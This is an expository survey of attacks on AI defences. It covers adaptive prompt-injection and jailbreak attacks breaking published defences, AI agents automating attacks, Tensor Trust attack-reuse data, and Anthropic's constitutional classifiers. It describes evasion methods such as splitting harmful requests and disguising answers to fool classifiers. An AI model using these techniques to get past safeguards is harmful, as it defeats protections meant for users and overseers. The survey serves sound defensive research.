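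In a reply on the Glaze website, the makers conceded that the attackers' code produced better pictures than their own reconstruction of the attack, but said that the effect varied a good deal between styles and artists, and that Glaze 2.1 offered stronger protection. Both sides may be right, since an average over many artists can hide some whose work is hard to copy. As with Fawkes, though, the new version came too late for pictures that artists had already published.

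In 2025 a group from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented *LightShed*, which removes the alterations these tools make to people's pictures. Because the tools are publicly available, LightShed can use them to generate its own altered pictures and learn what the alterations look like. It detected 99.98 per cent of pictures altered by NightShade, a related tool meant to damage the generators that train on its pictures, and raised no false alarms. It also works on Glaze. Removing the alterations defeats the protection. Detection alone would not hurt artists who want to keep their work out of a generator, because a company that discards every altered picture is doing what they ask. Glaze and NightShade have been downloaded almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025).

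### Breaking defences with AI agents

A small number of specialists made nearly all the breaks in this field, so how long a defence lasted depended partly on whether one of them had time to attack it. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break defences. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to return the pictures with alterations no larger than the usual limit. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy drops below half of what it was. The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 that specialists had rewritten as exercises for students.

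General-purpose coding agents broke none of the published defences. The researchers then built an agent that works in four stages, starting with getting the classifier to run and ending with a many-step attack. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 18 of the 24 exercises but far fewer of the 51 published defences. The paper gives that number as 6 in some places and 9 in another. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent broke 11 of the published defences but only 13 of the exercises.

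The exercises also use defences from the research literature, so most of the gap must come from the state of the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 classifiers to run in a usable form, and obtained a gradient for 22. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain. Excluding those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was 31 per cent. These defences survived the agents because of untidy programming and obsolete software rather than robustness.

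Obfuscated gradients stopped some attacks. When the gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right correction, a skill that Tramèr and colleagues thought impossible to automate. The models' training data may have included published successful attacks on some of the defences, but giving the models the relevant paper made no significant difference. A perfect score may be impossible because the collection includes a few forms of adversarial training, which can keep more than half of their accuracy under every known attack.

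The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, and the whole collection took a day or two. At that price an attacker can try every defence as soon as its code appears, without choosing which ones are worth a specialist's time. The success rates are for models from early 2025. Most of the attempts failed at running and repairing unfamiliar code, which agents have since become much better at, so current agents would probably achieve well above 21 per cent.

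## Published defences for language models, before and after adaptation

By 2020 nearly all researchers who defended image classifiers were at least trying to test their work with adaptive attacks, but those who defend language models mostly went back to static ones. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), developers commonly either reuse a list of attacks that worked on older models or run a general-purpose attack program with little compute and without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice for image classifiers a decade earlier.

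Most of these defences are meant to stop either jailbreaks or prompt injections. A *jailbreak* is an input from a user that makes a language model comply with requests it is meant to refuse, such as a request for help making a weapon. A *prompt injection* is text placed in a model's input that makes it set aside its operator's instructions. The attacker is often a third party, who might hide instructions in an email for the victim's AI assistant to read. Prompt injections work because models do not reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from the material they are working on.

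### What each kind of defence assumes

*Prompting* defences give the model extra instructions. Spotlighting uses special symbols to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are designed to stop attacks that distract the model from its task, but an attacker can instead present the malicious action as part of the task. RPO uses a program to search for instructions that block known jailbreaks, so it relies on new jailbreaks resembling the old ones.

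*Training* defences change the model itself. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all train the model on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also resist attacks it has not seen. Adversarial training of image classifiers worked only when it kept generating strong new attacks against the current version of the classifier, and Nasr and colleagues think the same is true for language models.

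A *filter* is a separate model that reads the input or output and blocks anything that looks like an attack. It relies on malicious text looking different from ordinary text, but an injected instruction can read like a routine office request. A filter that blocked all such requests would make the assistant useless for office work.

Other defences use a secret marker or hidden test. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the untrusted text. If the model does not repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the assistant takes the same actions again, the untrusted text probably caused them. Both defences assume that the attacker can't write text that passes the hidden test. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence can keep the word secret but should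 not rely on attackers being unaware of the test.

### Twelve defences under adapted attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences of these four kinds. Their automated attacks all work in a loop. A program proposes some text, scores the result and uses the most promising attempts to write the next ones. In the version they used most, a language model does the rewriting. Another version uses reinforcement learning to train the attacking model on its scores. The researchers gave that model the description of the method from each defence's paper. When attacking filters, the search program also received the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have.

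Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded on more than 90 per cent of tasks against most of the defences. The rate was 98 per cent against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against MetaSecAlign, it rose from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent. Data Sentinel's developers had found that it missed almost no attacks, but the adapted attack got past it every time.

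The researchers tested the remaining seven defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant handles simulated email, calendars and travel bookings. The table shows the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. The static attack used a single ready-made template, while the adapted attack was allowed up to 800 attempts per task. The last column covers only the tasks on which the adapted attack succeeded.

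| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Static attack success | Adapted attack success | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
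| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The adapted attack was also much more successful without a defence, so part of the rise in each row comes from a stronger attack with more attempts. A defence's effect is the difference between its row and the first row. Against the adapted attack, Spotlighting lowered the success rate by 1 percentage point and PIGuard by 29.

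Some of these defences barely stopped even the static attack. Nasr and colleagues mention static attack success rates as low as 1 per cent for the prompting defences, but Spotlighting reached 1 per cent only when the assistant was MetaSecAlign, which let through just 5 per cent with no added defence. A low success rate can therefore partly reflect the strength of the model on which the defence was tested.

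OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini shows how little a static test may reveal about a model. The template never worked on it, with or without a defence, yet the adapted attack succeeded on 75 per cent of tasks when the model had no defence. With Spotlighting, the attack succeeded on 47 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. They expect that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, and they note that results vary widely between runs.

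PIGuard held up best, lowering the adapted attack's success rate by 26 to 39 percentage points across four models. It also nearly halved the number of legitimate tasks Gemini completed. Protect AI was just as disruptive but gave much less protection. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain as strong if its owner adjusted it to interfere less with legitimate tasks.

### How much effort the attacks took

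The study tested whether the defences could be broken, not how long they would last, and it gave the attackers plenty of computing power. Even so, the search attack usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. The reinforcement-learning attack used 32 sessions of five attempts for each task.

The attack on Data Sentinel made almost no progress early in its training, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved them. A tester with a smaller budget could have stopped before that point and reported that the defence was robust. Against other defences the attack improved more gradually, so a tester who stopped early would still have had some warning.

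The search succeeded less often against MELON when the design was kept secret. With Meta's Llama 3.3 as the assistant, it succeeded on 76 per cent of tasks without information about MELON and on 95 per cent with full details of the method.

The researchers also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Participants could watch what the assistant did with their text, but were not told whether a defence was running. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that the search attack also attempted. The search succeeded on 69 per cent of them. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of people could try each combination while the search had one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

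The results look different when measured by success per attempt. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON reduced the share of submissions that succeeded from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent. That reduction would matter to an owner who can block a sender after a few failures. But such rates are hard to interpret. On five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it, perhaps because participants had practised on the undefended version.

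Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group of defences, including a system called CaMeL. In these designs the assistant plans its actions from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text, so the text can't add new actions to the plan. The attacks would have failed against them in most of the chosen scenarios. This protection works even when attackers know about it, but only for tasks that the assistant can plan in advance, which excludes those where it has to read an email to find out what to do next.

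### Gemini before and after training

A company that develops its own model can attack it and train the next version on the results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5. In the main tests, a simulated user mentioned something private, such as a passport number, then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar entry that an attacker had written. The attack succeeded only if Gemini sent the private information to the attacker. The attacker had to write one text that would work in many conversations they had never seen.

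The tests used a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defence against this kind of attack, although the public version had additional safeguards. In every set-up, at least one of three automated attacks produced a text that worked in over 70 per cent of conversations. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

The researchers then generated thousands of successful attacks and paired them with responses in which the model ignored the attacker and completed the user's task. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs and also used reinforcement learning. They first tested the new model on a set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0, compared with 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5.

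They then reran the automated attacks, this time directly against Gemini 2.5. TAP and Actor-Critic write their attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random-looking characters to a plain instruction. The table gives the share of conversations in which the best text from each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
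|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47 per cent, meaning the average fall in percentage points over the six comparisons. But an attacker can choose the method that works best, and the highest success rate fell by 46 points for email and only 5 for the calendar. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain the difference.

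The researchers say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the new attacks. But the gap between 18 and 94.6 per cent is only a rough measure of its novelty advantage, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

Adapting an attack did not always improve it. Before developing Gemini 2.5, the team tried three attacks on each of eight defences added to Gemini 2.0. The adapted attack did worse than the unadapted one in eight of the 24 combinations. Shi and colleagues suspect the cause is something like the gradient masking seen in image classifiers. A tester should therefore try both the adapted and unadapted attacks and report the higher success rate.

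Warning, one of the eight defences, did much better than most. It follows the untrusted text with an instruction telling the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, TAP succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 with this defence and 6.2 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5.

That is a surprisingly good result for a prompting defence. Prompt Sandwiching also puts a reminder after the untrusted text, and it failed 95 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One likely reason is that the warning forbids exactly what the attacker in this test wanted. It may be less useful against an attacker who wants the assistant to delete a file, and it could stop the assistant from sending a user's passport number to a travel agent when the user asks it to.

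### More attempts and partial protection

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how often attacks succeed when attackers can keep trying. Language models acted as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacker could change its approach based on the defender's earlier responses, while the defender treated every attempt as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded in 0 to 1 per cent of contests when only the first attempt was counted, and in 8.3 to 19.0 per cent over 15 rounds.

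These figures do not measure how much the attackers learned, because repeated attempts alone could produce a similar rise. An attacker with an independent 1 per cent chance on each attempt has about a 14 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. Either way, a test that allows one attempt is a poor guide to how well a defender withstands many.

Attacks had similar overall success rates against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (11.1 per cent), but in one scenario they succeeded 60 per cent of the time against Opus and 7 per cent against GPT-5.4. An attacker who finds such a weakness can concentrate on it. Using three different attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as using the best one alone, so a defence that has held against one attacker may not hold against another.

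Some defences keep part of their effect after attackers adapt. In *Defense-as-Skill*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) developed SkillSonar for AI agents that load "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular kinds of work. A malicious skill can do its ordinary job while making the agent leak files. SkillSonar is itself a skill that tells the agent to check whether each sensitive action fits the user's task.

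With the GLM-5 model, SkillSonar reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 48.2 to 10.4 per cent. For attack types that its developers had not used to improve it, the rate fell from 60.6 to 11.5 per cent. The researchers then let an attacking agent revise malicious skills three times against the finished guard. These adapted attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of cases, compared with 45.1 per cent when the same process ran without a guard. SkillSonar therefore stopped about half of the adapted attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, down from about four fifths of the fixed ones.

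Three revisions is few compared with the 800 attempts in the twelve-defence study, so a more persistent attacker might do better. The guard also still protected against some kinds of adapted attack much better than others. Those on privacy succeeded only 8.3 per cent of the time, but those in a category that covers misleading claims about what a skill does succeeded 43.3 per cent of the time, compared with 53.3 per cent without the guard.

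Most of SkillSonar's protection depended on an added instruction explicitly telling the agent to consult it. When the researchers installed SkillSonar without that instruction, fixed attacks succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time, or 58.2 per cent for the unfamiliar types. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a more advanced malicious skill may try to make the agent ignore SkillSonar.

An adapted attack can also defeat a defence almost completely. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that judges groups of similar queries as well as each query separately. An existing attack succeeded on 77 per cent of harmful requests against an ordinary classifier and 0 per cent against the new one. After the researchers adapted the attack, it succeeded on 97 per cent against the new classifier.

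### Attack research by AI

AI now does much of the design work that Tramèr and colleagues thought impossible to automate. In the twelve-defence study, a language model wrote the attacks, but people still had to build the search program and decide how to score its attempts. *Claudini* (2026) reports that automated AI research discovered state-of-the-art algorithms for attacking language models. There, AI improved the search method itself, which specialists had done until then.

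AI can also shorten the time between an attack's publication and its use by others. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, built a system that turns research papers on jailbreaks into working programs. One AI agent reads the paper and writes a plan, another writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. The system reproduced 30 attacks in 28.2 minutes each on average, and 82 per cent of runs finished within an hour. Adding an attack to a test collection by hand often took weeks or months after publication.

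The average success rate of the reproduced attacks was within 0.26 percentage points of the papers' average, but individual results differed by 5.7 points on average, ranging from 16 points below the reported rate to 20 above it. The original code was available for 22 of the 30 attacks, which made the task easier. The system built the other eight from the text of the paper alone.

Jailbreak Foundry reproduces published attacks but does not adapt them to new defences. It mainly threatens defences that have survived because few attackers had bothered to implement those attacks. Defenders can use it too. Fang and colleagues built it to keep safety tests up to date, and developers now have less reason to test against last year's list of jailbreaks.

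### Defences that update themselves

Like attackers, a defence might learn from every attempt. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that writes itself new rules without retraining the model. After each task, a second call to the same model judges whether the assistant did something harmful. If it did, the system derives a general rule from the failure, such as what to check before running a certain kind of command. It stores the rule with related ones and adds the most relevant rules to the instructions for later tasks.

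The researchers tested the defence with two attack programs that revise their jailbreaks based on the model's responses. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each program succeeded.

| Model and attack | No defence | Best of four other defences | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
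| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The defence helped most on DeepSeek, the model that was easiest to attack. On the other two models, its advantage over the best alternative was sometimes less than two percentage points. Attacks that still succeeded also took more attempts. Out of 100 harmful requests to DeepSeek, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 without a defence, after a median of 3 attempts. With the defence, it succeeded on 10, after a median of 11.5.

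Le and colleagues also tested how much of the protection came from continual updating. They let the system learn from the first 100 harmful requests, then stopped it from adding rules while X-Teaming continued to attack. Over the whole run, attacks succeeded on 13.4 per cent of requests, compared with 9.4 per cent when the system kept learning and 23.4 per cent without a defence. The early rules therefore provided about 10 of the 14 percentage points of protection, and later updates provided the other 4. Updating might matter more in a longer run, if attackers find ways round the early rules.

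Both attack programs are general-purpose, though. They react to the model's responses, but unlike the attacking model in the twelve-defence study, they were not given the defence's paper to study. An attacker who knew about the stored rules might try to avoid triggering the relevant ones or to corrupt the memory. Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers corrupted the memory of other agents that learn from experience.

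The system also has to fail before it can learn. It starts with no rules unless its owner supplies some, and most of the successful jailbreaks in the tests came early. It learns nothing from a harmful response that its judge misses, and wrong judgements can make it too strict. When it kept learning during harmless tasks, the judge sometimes misclassified a legitimate step as an attack, and the resulting rule blocked similar tasks later.

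## Tensor Trust: attacks and repairs recorded in an online game

Self-Evolving Defense writes its own repairs, but in most systems a person has to notice the breach and fix it. Tensor Trust, an online game released in 2023, recorded thousands of people noticing and fixing breaches in their own defences while attacking other players.

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which each player owns a virtual bank account guarded by a language model. The owner writes an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. An attacker submits a text, which the game places between the two instructions, and breaks in if the model replies "access granted" and nothing else. Attackers see the model's reply but not the instructions. The game accepts a defence only if the access code works, so an owner can't win by telling the model to refuse everybody.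 A successful attacker takes up to a tenth of the owner's balance, and a failed attack earns the owner a small reward.

Players can also read every attack on their own account, including its full text, the model's reply and the outcome. The designers wanted players to use this history to repair their defences and expected them to copy successful attacks.

The game's public database records the time and outcome of each attack and when players saved new defences. Few other collections include the repairs. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with 137,063 recorded chats against 44 defences. Attackers broke every defence at least once, but the teams submitted their defences before the attacks began and could not repair them afterwards.

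### Who reused the attacks they received

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed all 563,349 attack records from 17 June 2023 to 17 February 2024. About 416,000 were attacks on other players, and 7.9 per cent of those succeeded. The rest were tests that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area.

Chen and colleagues tested whether players reused the attacks they received. Active players both receive and make more attacks, so comparing one player with another would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared different texts for the same player at the same moment. For each attack a player received, they selected up to five comparison texts that other people had sent in the previous 24 hours to accounts with the same model and a similar balance. They excluded any text that the player had already used or that reached the player within the next 14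 days. They then checked which texts the player used against somebody else within a week.

| What happened when the player received the text | Reused within a week |
|---|---|
| It broke the player's defence | 10.0% |
| It made the model reveal the access code | 7.4% |
| The reply began with "access granted" but continued | 1.0% |
| It failed in some other way | 0.72% |
| The player never received it (matched texts) | 0.03% |

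Much of the gap between 10.0 and 0.03 per cent is unsurprising, because players could read other people's attacks in the game only through the attack history. To use a matched text, they had to invent it themselves or hear about it elsewhere.

The gap in reuse between successful and failed attacks is more informative, because players could read both. Text quality may explain part of this gap, but not all of it. The same text often beat some players and failed against others, and after adjusting for the defence and the sender, Chen and colleagues found that players were 7.3 percentage points more likely to reuse a text if it had beaten them. Players rarely reused near misses, even though most of the replies to these attacks looked like successes to a research assistant who did not know how the game had scored them.

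Nearly all the reuse came from players who were already attacking others. An attack's success raised the chance of reuse by 17.4 percentage points among players who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week, but by only 0.4 points among those who had made none. Only 77 of the game's 3,244 attackers had received an attack before making their first, and only six of them used a text they had received in that first attack. Being attacked therefore led hardly anyone to start attacking, but it gave existing attackers more effective texts. Texts that players had received before using them made up 8.9 per cent of the attacks in this part of the analysis and 23.2 per cent of the successful ones.

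Swire compares a hidden defence to a covered pit, where a trespasser who falls in may warn friends. In Tensor Trust, players whose defences were broken also spread the attack by reusing it. The longest apparent chain passed through seven players, and in two thirds of cases players reused an attack only on people other than the one who had sent it. Of all the reuse of successful attacks over two weeks, 81 per cent took place on the first day. A breach of one player's defence can therefore expose other players to the same attack sooner.

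### What happened after a breach

Chen and colleagues grouped near-identical attack texts into families and counted a breach the first time a family succeeded against a given player. After 27 per cent of the 12,531 breaches, the breached player attacked somebody, tested a text or saved a defence within a week. These active players changed their defence within an hour after 32 per cent of their breaches and within a week after 78 per cent. Across all breaches, the figures were 9 and 21 per cent.

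The share of active owners who made repairs is somewhat inflated, because owners who read the attack history and left without doing anything are not counted as active. Many of the changes may also have been unrelated to the breach. A successful attack raised the chance that a player changed their defence within a day by only 3.3 percentage points compared with a failed attack on the same player.

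After a change, later attacks from the same family were much less successful:

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Against the player who changed the defence | 52% | 22% |
| By the same families against other players, over the same periods | 25% | 26% |

Attacks can become less successful for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as a company updating its model or attackers running out of good variations. Either would probably have lowered the success rate against other players too, but the second row shows that this rate hardly moved. The comparison also shows that the players who changed their defences had been about twice as vulnerable to these attacks as everyone else, and were slightly less vulnerable than average afterwards.

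The figures before and after the change come largely from different breaches. Attackers returned before the change in 309 cases and after it in 1,243. In the 218 cases with attacks both before and after, the success rate fell from 54 to 24 per cent. Chen and colleagues also calculated, from the 203 breaches with enough attacks to compare, that the rate fell 24.5 percentage points more for these players than for others (95 per cent interval 13.3 to 36.2).

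Those 203 breaches are an atypical subset, making up under 8 per cent of the 2,688 that led to a changed defence within a week. The defences' owners took a median of 16.8 hours to make the change, compared with 2.9 hours across all 2,688, presumably because a quick repair leaves little time for a second attack beforehand. Five attack families account for 45 per cent of the weight in the estimate, but the estimated fall is still at least 22 points when any one of them is left out.

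Attackers also chose whether to return. One who notices that a defence has changed may give up or try dozens of variations, and either choice affects the success rate without changing the defence's strength. Defences were also selected just after they had failed, so some improvement might follow by chance. Chance probably isn't the main explanation, because when owners changed nothing, later attacks from the same family still succeeded 55 per cent of the time. But owners who leave a broken defence in place may differ from the others in ways that also affect this figure.

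The repairs worked best against the exact text that had broken the defence:

| Which later attacks count as the same | Extra fall in success rate, in percentage points | Breaches compared |
|---|---|---|
| Only the identical text | 47.4 | 126 |
| Very similar texts | 37.8 | 169 |
| Similar texts (the main definition) | 24.5 | 203 |
| Loosely similar texts | 16.5 | 193 |

Each row rests on a different set of breaches, but the pattern suggests that many owners had blocked a particular wording more than the weakness behind it. *Tensor Trust: An online game to uncover prompt injection vulnerabilities*, a post by Watkins, Wang and colleagues about the game's first weeks, mentions defences players designed against one specific attack. An attacker can get round part of such a repair by rewording the attack. The protection lost this way is a novelty advantage, which the defence had only against attacks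 its owner had already seen.

### How long the repaired defences lasted

The success rate per attack does not show how many repaired defences failed again. When attackers returned after a change, they made about eight further attempts on average with the same family of attack. If each attempt were independent and had a 22 per cent chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed about 86 per cent of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, and some accounts receive far more than others, so the true share of repaired defences that failed again could be much lower. Chen and colleagues do not report that share, and they stop following each defence seven days after the breach.

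The original study covers a longer period but tracks attack strategies instead of individual defences. Toyer and colleagues sorted 3,912 successful attacks by strategy and plotted how common each strategy was over nine weeks. Most players began with simple direct requests. Many later adopted a particularly effective role-play, and by the end they were exploiting a rare word that confused GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers attribute these waves to the game's attack history, which lets a successful strategy spread until most active accounts have a robust defence against it.

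That explanation is plausible, but the plot alone can't confirm it, because a strategy's share of attacks also falls when players discover a better one, even if the old one still works. The later study found no decline in the breaching families' success against other players, though its periods of less than a week may be too short to show one.

Neither study gives a survival curve, which would show the share of defences still unbroken after each length of time, and nobody else appears to have published one for the game. An analyst could build one from the public data by timing each defence from when it came into use until another player first broke it. The game recorded saved defences from 24 July 2023, and Chen and colleagues count about 54,000 of the 118,377 as having been in use. If the owner replaced a defence before anyone broke it, or the records ended first, the analyst would know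 only that it had lasted at least that long.

An analyst could then compare players' first defences with those they introduced after a breach, and should count the attacks each defence received as well as the days it lasted. A defence's lifetime should end when the model reveals the access code, because attackers usually enter the code in a separate attempt. Owners may also replace a defence after seeing several attacks nearly succeed. If such defences were about to fail, treating them like any other unbroken defence would make lifetimes look too long.

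Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, measured how long defences lasted in a simpler setting, where nobody repaired them. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells tools for checking such defences. Their automated attacker sent ten messages per round to a model guarding three secrets and learned from the replies. They scored leaks from 0 to 1, where 1 is full disclosure, and counted 0.9 as a failure. Five defences that relied on a language model to recognise or resist attacks failed after 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277 rounds. In a shorter test of 25 rounds, all five had already begun to leak, but their worst scores were between 0.05 and 0.7, so a tester who stopped there would have seen no failures. In the longer test, the failures came suddenly, after long periods in which the model had revealed almost nothing.

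Two other defences were unbroken after 500 rounds. Both included a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the secret instructions. But the researchers detected leaks by searching replies for the same kind of text, so a disguised secret could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. In the contest that Debenedetti and colleagues organised, successful attackers disguised secrets to get past filters.

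### Old models, short texts and play money

Tensor Trust ran on three models from 2023, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the defender in 78 per cent of attacks on other players. Some later models resist the recorded attacks much better. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini withstood 86 per cent of attacks from the game's benchmark when the defence was in a system message, the type of instruction with the highest priority, and 76 per cent when it was in a developer message, which ranks lower. Extra training raised these figures to 94 and 91 per cent. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports far worse results for Llama 3.1, which withstood 25.8 per cent of attacks that sought access directly and 16.7 per cent of those that tried to extract the code.

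The recorded texts are static attacks when used against these newer models. Llama's results show that attacks from 2023 still work on some later models, but GPT-5 Mini's results don't measure how well it would resist players who could study it. The twelve-defence study found a wide gap between fixed and adapted attacks on the same model.

The game also restricted defences to an opening instruction of up to 300 tokens (words or parts of words) and a closing one of up to 200, so players could not add a filter or train the model. An attack was a single message of at most 500 tokens. The results therefore provide little evidence about defences that combine several parts, or about attackers who work through a long conversation.

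Losing play money does no real harm, which may be why so many owners left broken defences in place. A company with customers' data at risk would have more reason to act quickly. Attacking was also easier than it usually is elsewhere, because the rules allowed it and players could pick targets from a list. But to protect beginners, the game made strong players follow restrictions when they attacked lower-ranked accounts, such as writing without vowels. This probably made some weak defences last longer, and a survival curve would have to allow for that.

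## Safeguards on deployed frontier models

A company that sells access to a frontier model (one of the most capable available) can use several safeguards at once and change them at any time, whereas Tensor Trust players could defend an account only with two short texts. These companies try hardest to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

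The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025, describes the usual layers of safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. Separate classifiers check what users send and what the model writes, and block anything that looks dangerous. Developers can also monitor accounts, ban malicious users, and fix weaknesses that outside testers report, sometimes for a bounty.

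Some of these layers contribute much more than others. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested different layers on a sample of prompts that paid attackers had written against a guarded version of Anthropic's model Claude. A version with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16 per cent of the prompts, probably because the attackers had changed many of the questions beyond recognition to evade the safeguards. Refusal training lowered the figure to 14 per cent. Adding a classifier that screened requests reduced it to 2 per cent, and adding a second that screened answers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The attackers knew about the classifiers when they wrote the prompts, so surprise does not explain this effect.

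### Constitutional Classifiers and the people paid to break them

The "constitution" in the name is a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample requests and answers for each item on the list. Other programs translate, rephrase and disguise the samples, partly with known jailbreaks, and the developers train the classifiers on the results. The developers can cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new samples. The answer classifier updates its score with every token the model writes, so it can stop an answer in mid-sentence.

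Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent *universal jailbreaks*, which work on nearly all harmful requests in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps. Someone who needs detailed answers to ten questions, and has an independent 60 per cent chance of getting each, has only a 0.6 per cent chance of getting all ten. In practice the chances are not independent, and an attacker may find some of the answers elsewhere, but a method that works every time is clearly more dangerous than occasional lapses in a model's safeguards.

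Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). To succeed, they had to obtain answers to ten questions, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. None of their 113 reports achieved this for all ten. One appeared to only because a programming error let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the response.

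The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it too strict for commercial use. An improved version, trained to block chemical-weapons content, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It stopped over 95 per cent of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Claude without classifiers. Those attempts did not adapt to the defence, though, and the paid attackers had never tried to break this version.

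In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a version of Claude protected by safeguards, in a challenge with eight levels. Anthropic reported that participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, four passed every level, and one found a universal jailbreak.

### What Anthropic changed afterwards

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing uncovered. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. Such attacks made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another. Cunningham and colleagues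 were not reassured, because the large difference between the two suggests that a third attack might reduce the model's capability less.

Anthropic replaced the request classifier with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the answer together with the question. It cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers. The next design was cheaper because a small classifier screened all traffic and passed only about a tenth of it to a larger one.

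In the current design, a *linear probe* does the screening. It calculates a weighted sum of numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing, so it costs almost nothing. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

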